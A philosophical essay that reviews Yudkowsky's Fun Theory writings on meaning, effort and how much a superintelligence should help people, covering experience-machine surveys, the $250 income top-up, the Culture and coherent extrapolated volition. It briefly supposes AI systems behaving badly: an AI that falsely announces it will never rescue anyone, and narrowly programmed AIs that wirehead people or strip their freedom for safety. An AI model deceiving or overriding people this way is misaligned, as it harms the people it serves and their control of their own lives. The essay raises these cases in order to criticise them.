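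The comments on "High Challenge" show how hard it is to settle the matter by asking people. One reader pointed out that anyone turned into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, wouldn't want it to stop. Another replied that most people wouldn't object to having a slab of jelly for a brain either, once they had one. On this view, a wireheaded brain is just broken. The first reader asked what it no longer works *for*, since it still has experiences. The jelly comparison does show that contentment after the change proves little, but a refusal beforehand is also weak evidence, because it comes from someone who has never tried it.

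### Whose legs are they?

Yudkowsky himself raises a problem with giving so much weight to your own strength. You never designed your leg muscles, he writes, so you're racing with strength that isn't yours, and a race between robot cars is "a purer contest of their designers".

Two commenters pointed out that the designers didn't design their own brains either. One of them added that if people repeatedly redesigned their brains, they might all arrive at the same design, which would make the contest dull. Otherwise, their original advantages would carry over, perhaps amplified, and the contest would be as impure as ever. Judging people by effort wouldn't help, because some are born with more willpower than others.

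Yudkowsky answered, "I didn't say pure, I said purer." He argued that running on legs you wrote yourself is a purer contest than running on muscles you don't understand, and that the same is true of thinking with a mind you have rewritten. You can never make yourself from nothing, but your brain could become "Truly Part Of You".

Ownership plausibly comes in degrees. An athlete's trained legs are more her own doing than her height is, and pressing a button is less her own doing than either. But Yudkowsky's reply switches between designing something and understanding it, and people don't seem to care about either in a race. A physiologist who understands muscles perfectly doesn't own her 1,500 metres run any more than a champion who has never studied physiology owns hers.

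He returned to the idea three days later in "Living By Your Own Strength". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while we depend on tools we don't understand and couldn't make. Our civilization needs specialists to survive, but a richer one could treat life as a way of "internalizing new strengths". *31 Laws of Fun* advises asking what people could do with their own brains and bodies, "or tools they understand how to build". *Free to Optimize* describes living by your own strength as steering your own future, even if imperfectly.

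Readers of the summary weren't convinced by the history. One noted that our ancestors already divided their labour among men, women, children and slaves. Another asked whether you'd rather make your own tools or buy them from someone who knows how, and get on with your life.

Gwen Bradford's account in *Achievement* (2015) doesn't require a runner to have built her own legs. For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product. To be competent, you have to understand well enough how your actions bring about the result. A runner can know that she'll win by saving her strength for the last lap without knowing how muscle fibres contract. Pressing the "Win" button isn't an achievement because it isn't difficult. In an arranged race, you may make a huge effort, but your rivals' agreement secures the win.

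Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, which is a problem when people find things easy. On this account, a pianist who masters a hard piece in an afternoon seems to have achieved less than an amateur who struggles with it for a year. Counting the pianist's years of practice as effort may help, but not for a true prodigy, who needed little. The problem also affects Yudkowsky, who wants people in a eutopia to grow stronger over time, because their old races will get easier and they will have to keep finding harder ones.

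### Do people want this?

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked people to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation, and whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about their real life, compared with 13% when they were told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% when they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

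If people valued only reality, most would have unplugged every time. De Brigard explains the results as a preference for the status quo, whether or not it's virtual. In that case, the usual refusal to enter Nozick's machine may come partly from reluctance to change. People might also have a different motive for staying, since unplugging would mean losing everyone they know. Strikingly, one person in eight still chose reality when it meant a prison cell. The prison result is weak evidence against Nozick, who explicitly wasn't asking whether the machine is better than a dire alternative.

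De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the list of possible biases and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning. This is good evidence that a place needn't be physical to be meaningful, but it does little to show that your companions or opponents needn't be real, because Second Life is full of other people.

Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice by describing a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5% of 82 people said the stranger should choose the machine life, whereas only 16% of 79 people would plug into Nozick's original machine. The status quo may not explain all of this difference, because Weijers also asked people what somebody else should do rather than what they would do themselves. Nearly half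 still chose reality for the stranger, which is hard to explain if they thought only experiences count.

Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely studied effort more directly in their 2012 experiments on the "IKEA effect". People who assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people who got a ready-made one bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people bid 23 cents for origami they had folded themselves, while others would pay only 5 cents for the same piece. The effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built or didn't get to finish it. As with the crocheter, effort seemed to matter only when it led to a result.

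But the origami folders also wrongly expected other people to share their high opinion of their work, so effort may simply have biased their judgement. Assembling a storage box also doesn't give anyone's life meaning.

How much this matters depends on your theory of value. Yudkowsky's test directly counts what people want on reflection, though a quick survey answer involves little reflection. Toby could accept every number and still say that people often want things that don't make their lives better. Nozick could accept them too, because he thinks contact with reality matters even for someone who doesn't want it.

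People also disagree more than the averages show. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) objected on her own behalf to many of the laws on Yudkowsky's list. Asking what people can do for themselves, she wrote, leaves out what they can do for each other. She thought gifts were good and wrote that "Specialization is not evil." She might want to play the flute now, without waiting until she gets round to whittling one in "century seventeen". In the comments she added that she didn't want to eat bugs for fifty years while she worked out how to fire ceramics so that she could cook. Her friend SarahC saw more appeal in self-reliance, because for many people she knew, the worst thing in their lives was knowing that they weren't good at much.

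One commenter on Alicorn's post would happily enter an experience machine that worked as advertised. Another asked whether Abraham Lincoln, facing a terrible war, should have plugged in and freed virtual slaves instead. A third wouldn't leave real friends who needed help, but wouldn't mind starting again with an entirely simulated social circle if it was just as engaging. That commenter might not need real opponents in a race either.

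Another reader replied that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce, and that an AI would need a way of working out what the rules should be. Alicorn worried that somebody would enforce them anyway. She plans to try making her own butter one day, but she's glad she doesn't have to make it every time she wants scrambled eggs. If an AI could get her out of trouble and chose to let her struggle, she'd resent it, as she resented busywork at school.

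## The AI that tops up your income: how much help is too much

An AI that got Alicorn out of every kind of trouble would create the opposite problem. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Free to Optimize* (January 2009), where he asks how a superintelligence could make people's lives much better and still leave them in charge of how their lives turn out.

### The $250 gift

Suppose a superintelligence wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It correctly predicts that you'll earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You then earn the rest. To what extent have you lived by your own strength?

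Yudkowsky answers with an argument between two voices. One calculates that you made 99.975% of the money. The other says that if you had decided to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the whole $1,000,000. You would have had a million either way, so you weren't really steering your future.

They disagree about whether the outcome would have been different if you had chosen differently (counterfactual dependence). The answer depends on what you hold fixed. The AI has already given you $250 and gone, so if you stop working now, you'll have $250. But if you had been the sort of person who was going to stop working, the AI would have given you more.

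The same issue comes up in Newcomb's Problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. One-boxers take only the closed box, because people who decide to do that nearly always find the million in it. The second voice is a one-boxer and reasons about the AI's gift in the same way. The table shows what you end up with on that reasoning.

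| The AI's policy | Total if you work | Total if you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast your earnings and top them up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give everyone a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Give everyone $250, with no forecast | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it interferes less than the top-up does, because every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. Under the top-up, you end up with either your earnings or $1,000,000, whichever is larger. Below a million, each dollar you earn reduces the gift by a dollar, as happens with some welfare benefits.

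Other policies fall in between. If the AI gave you $1,000,000 minus fifty cents for every dollar you earned, working would leave you $499,875 better off. A less accurate forecast would also leave you some control. Suppose the AI always recognizes a hard worker but mistakes one idler in ten for a worker and gives that idler $250. Idlers would then end up with $99,975 less than workers on average.

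The first voice finds this a bit scary. The one-boxer would happily accept $250 from an AI that gave it to everybody, but objects to the same $250 from an AI that worked out exactly how much was needed. So the gift's value to the one-boxer depends on the AI's reasoning as well as on what it does. The first voice asks how a Friendly AI is supposed to help someone like that, and whether one-boxers aren't supposed to care only about what works.

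The one-boxer replies that sometimes we care only about what works, as with the cancer cure, but that here we care who earned the money because the journey matters. If people don't want an outside agent to steer them too hard, a Friendly AI has to respect that preference, even if it is awkward to describe.

One commenter suggested a simpler description, based on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. You don't need to know how the AI thinks to apply this test. In a trick case from the dialogue, the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, and the one-boxer also objects to that gift. The objection makes sense on the commenter's test, because this AI would have given you the full $1,999,750 if you had done nothing.

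Another commenter said that your future still depends strongly on your choice, because you can either work and earn riches or live in idleness on the AI's money. This seems right, and it means the one-boxer exaggerates. The AI has determined how much money you'll have, but you still decide how to spend your days. Someone who loves their job may hardly mind the AI's help, while someone who works long hours to support a family has lost their reason for doing so.

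### Two ways for help to go wrong

Yudkowsky describes help as another agent steering your future in roughly the direction you're steering it yourself. Human helpers leave plenty for you to do because they can't predict or control very much, but a superintelligence might leave you little.

He names two dangers. Help can be so strong that the outcomes you want no longer depend on your choices. And people can be so confident of getting help that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength. His example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who could still do all sorts of things but may not be motivated enough to do them. (He adds that not every overhelped child turns out like this, and that genes matter too.)

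Either danger can occur without the other. If the AI secretly tops up your income, you may work as hard as ever, although your effort makes no difference to your total income. If you wrongly expect a large inheritance, you may stop trying even though no help is coming.

Since the second danger depends on what people believe, an AI could lie by announcing that it will never rescue anyone and then rescuing people when things get bad. Yudkowsky says this trick "didn't work too well" for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve before and during the 2008 financial crisis. A superintelligence might be a better liar, but he still rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Lying also wouldn't reduce the first danger.

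Another option is to change people so that they work just as hard when they expect help. Yudkowsky would rather change the environment first, and alter minds slowly, if at all.

### An easy route that you never take

Making the AI's help optional may not be enough. Like the "Win" button, an offer of money can do harm even if you never accept it. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a corridor, always visible out of the corner of your eye, that bypasses all the enemies and gives you every item and experience point you would have earned by fighting them. He also suggests that you could write a story about a Devil who ruins someone's life by offering wishes that the person never accepts.

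An ideally rational agent could ignore the corridor, but people find resisting temptation tiring, and they may wonder why they're bothering with the aliens. One commenter pointed to *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where players can get round almost every obstacle by crawling through the ventilation system, and thought this undermined an otherwise well-designed game. Another was tempted to lower the difficulty in *Skyrim* after every hard battle, but still found the harder setting more satisfying overall, so the temptation doesn't always spoil a game.

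Yudkowsky also cites the psychologist Barry Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice*, which he admits he hadn't read, for the idea that more options can make people less happy. A commenter later linked to research that found no significant effect. The corridor example doesn't depend on Schwartz's idea, because it adds only one option and the problem is how that option changes the challenge.

But somebody would have to brick up the corridor, and a commenter asked whom you would trust to remove your choices. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in removing other adults' choices without their consent, though he thought this might be different with much greater minds. *31 Laws of Fun* offers the milder suggestion of putting dangerous options behind locks that are hard to open, so that people could reach them only once they were capable enough to know what they were doing.

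### Living alongside the Minds

An AI that made no offers could still be a problem. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy and good-looking, don't need money, and live about four hundred years. Superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and population centres. The Culture is an influential picture of the future. Boucher and McAvan (2026) write in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all named Banks's fiction as their preferred reading.

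According to Banks, the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works among less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky is unimpressed by this because the Minds could do the good works better and faster, which leaves people with "cute little roles" in a project that doesn't need them.

Yudkowsky asks whether you would prefer the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take over as the main characters. He compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children are supposed to be the heroes but the lion Aslan defeats the White Witch. The Minds cause this problem by being there and doing everything that matters, even if they never meddle with anybody.

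Yudkowsky's two remedies are to keep superintelligences off the "playing field" where people live, and to create people with different emotions, who don't mind being overshadowed. Chess offers some support for the first. Computers have played far better than any human for many years, but tournaments don't let them enter, and people still care a great deal about who becomes world champion. It's harder to see how this would work for medicine or physics, where people need the results that superintelligences could produce.

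He also hopes that people will gradually grow into Minds. A commenter pointed out that somebody among six billion people would want to do it immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else. The commenter thought that holding that person back until the others were ready would be an odd moral stance. It would also fit poorly with encouraging people to grow by their own strength.

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a similar world, in which technology has solved the practical problems and human effort is no longer needed. A commenter on *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* describes it as a future where AI has destroyed all of people's instrumental goals, the things they do for the sake of something else. The commenter infers that people would have no way to help or teach each other. That seems too strong. A child may want to learn to swim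 from her father even if a machine would teach her faster, and only he can give her that. But many people also want to do work that others need, and being able to teach his child to swim won't be much comfort to a surgeon whose patients all prefer a machine.

In Bostrom's world, effort is unnecessary because the machines will do whatever anyone asks. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence that is just as capable but leaves some things undone, so that people still have to do them.

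### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that a superintelligence change the rules of the world and then leave people alone. People pray to anything that resembles a god, he says, but nobody prays for gravity to ignore their aeroplane. They know that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, so they learn how it works and use it. The new rules could be kinder but just as stable, and people could understand them well enough to plan their own futures.

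Yudkowsky got the idea partly from law. As a boy he had to study medieval rabbis whose judgements were supposed to be wiser than modern ones, and he assumed that judges followed precedent out of the same respect for the past. He later learned that the main purpose of precedent is predictability. If you know how a court will treat a contract, you can decide whether to sign it. A judge who tried to produce the best result in each case would make that decision much harder.

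One commenter saw the same choice in the welfare state, and was about 99% sure they preferred fixed payments under fixed conditions to an official who decides how much money would be good for you. The flat gift of $1,000,000 is like the fixed payments, while the top-up is more like the official's decision.

But stable rules mean that the AI sometimes has to let a particular person fail. One commenter worried that people would despair if the game was too painful, and wanted to be able to drop out now and then for a rest. Believers have long defended God with a similar argument, that a world with regular laws is worth the accidents it allows. Yudkowsky can reply that the present rules are far worse than they need to be. A world could drop the rule that everybody grows old and dies, and still let you lose your savings on a restaurant that fails.

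Another commenter doubted that the improved rules would be simple enough to understand. Gravity is simple because it acts the same way on a child and a stone. A law of nature that caught falling children but let stones drop would have to recognize children. It would need something like intelligence to also tell a dangerous fall from an exciting one. The commenter feared that people would be living inside an alien mind that was "a bit more friendly". They suggested that it might be better if the mind at least seemed like a person, since we're good at predicting people.

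Yudkowsky answered that what matters is whether humans can predict the rules. Judges' reasoning is very complicated in absolute terms, but we can often guess their decisions because we think in similar ways. He also said that the process that chooses the rules can be incomprehensible as long as people can understand the rules themselves. This answers part of the objection, since you may not need to know how the world recognizes a child to know that it will catch one. But many cases will be unclear, such as a seventeen-year-old on a motorbike, and people will want to know how the rules apply to them.

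This seems difficult, judging by existing law. Yudkowsky graded modern legal systems "a low Fail" and proposed that one person should be able to read all the laws in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Commenters objected that simple laws leave many cases ambiguous, while precise laws need complicated language. One proposed a tax code about a page long, but another reader still had to check whether its higher rates applied to all income or only the part above each threshold.

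If humanity asks a superintelligence to leave some problems unsolved, it is choosing unnecessary obstacles, as the players of Suits's games do. But someone born into that world never agreed to the rules, and could reasonably ask why the AI won't help. Alicorn's complaint about busywork applies here too.

### What a simple goal would miss

Yudkowsky calls the desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent" a nontrivial part of human morality, and it illustrates why he thinks human value is complex. An AI whose only goal was for everyone to have at least $1,000,000 would choose the top-up over a flat gift, because the top-up fully achieves that goal and costs much less. The AI would choose it even though it makes your work irrelevant, because its goal gives no weight to whether your work matters.

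Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, states the general argument mathematically. Suppose what people value is a sum of many parts, U_1(x) + U_2(x) + ... + U_245(x), where x is the state of the world. Programmers who give an AI ten great moral principles have at best copied the first ten parts, probably with mistakes. The AI will then give up any amount of the other 235 for a small gain in those ten. If the list includes safety but leaves out liberty, the result is the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, who protect people from harm by taking away their freedom.

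The number 245 is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky says that human psychology doesn't follow such a formula. A simple sum can't easily represent the $250 case, where the same money is worth more or less depending on how you got it. This is a further problem for the ten principles, because a list could contain every ingredient of a good life and still leave out how they fit together.

*Fun Theory* gives the more familiar example of an AI that wireheads everyone forever. A hedonist like Toby would deny that this leaves out anything valuable. The top-up example doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows that an AI can go wrong in a less bizarre way. The AI gives people money they would be glad to have, and many of them might not notice for years that anything was missing.

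### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't program his own utopia

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), Yudkowsky says he imagines a superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and finally vanishing when nobody needs it. But he considers himself "barred" from programming this into an AI, though you might expect him to conclude that a Friendly AI should value challenge, self-reliance and stable rules.

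Yudkowsky's picture may reflect his own temperament, which is one reason to be wary of it. He writes that his most painful memories are of other people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. *Varieties of Doom* similarly argues that LessWrong readers, who are in a hurry to defeat death, dream of a future without hurry, much as the tired peasant dreamed of rest. Someone who hates interference may likewise dream of a god who leaves people alone.

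Yudkowsky wants the AI to follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition instead. He explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If you know the diamond is in box B, you don't help Fred by handing him box A, because he would have asked for B if he had known the facts. In the same way, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and acts where those wishes agree.

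A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

In the same document, Yudkowsky lists rules for what he calls a "Nice Place to Live". The AI would choose a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, and wouldn't optimize every detail of their lives. This is close to the proposal he made five years later. But he keeps the rules out of the AI's initial program because they are complicated guesses, which he says are "too much fun to speculate about", and because such things are harder to remove later than to add.

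Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why* that "even very meta loves are loves". Whether you love a particular woman or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, the love is still yours. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI his own love of a certain process for combining everyone's wishes, and that many people would see this as "an act of war against them".

Yudkowsky replied that a person who divides a pie into three equal shares isn't on the same moral level as one who seizes all of it, even though both are doing what they want. The opposite view would imply that George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

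The pie shows that fairness is more than one preference among many, but Hanson still has a point, because somebody has to decide who gets a share before the pie can be cut fairly. Yudkowsky admits in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different results. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much power one AI would have. Sotala explains in *AI-Foom Debate Summary* that Hanson expected AI development to be gradual and spread across many groups, so he saw less need for anyone to choose values for the whole world.

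Hanson later charged that people who worry about AI seek too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this charge implausible but thinks Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort". *Notes on Dynamism, Power and Virtue* quotes a passage arguing that preventing AI catastrophes by massively concentrating power wouldn't count as success, because a good future needs decentralized experiments. Yudkowsky's stable rules would leave room for such experiments, but a single AI would still have put the rules in place.

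Others doubt that humanity's wishes would converge at all. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* rejects the idea that there is a single human volition to discover, and borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of social progress as a large quilt that people keep sewing together. Coherent extrapolated volition can accommodate much of this disagreement, since the AI is supposed to act only where wishes agree and leave other choices open. But people may also value settling their disagreements themselves. If an AI correctly predicted the compromise they would reach and put it into effect immediately, they would lose the chance to do so, which is similar to the problem with the income top-up.

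A commenter on *Free to Optimize* asked whether Yudkowsky would reject humanity's extrapolated volition if it turned out not to include fun, or resign himself to a future with much less fun than was possible. His rule against programming in his own values seems to commit him to accepting the result. He can try to persuade people that they'd miss having something difficult to do. But if they knew more, thought it over and still preferred the top-up, the AI should give it to them.
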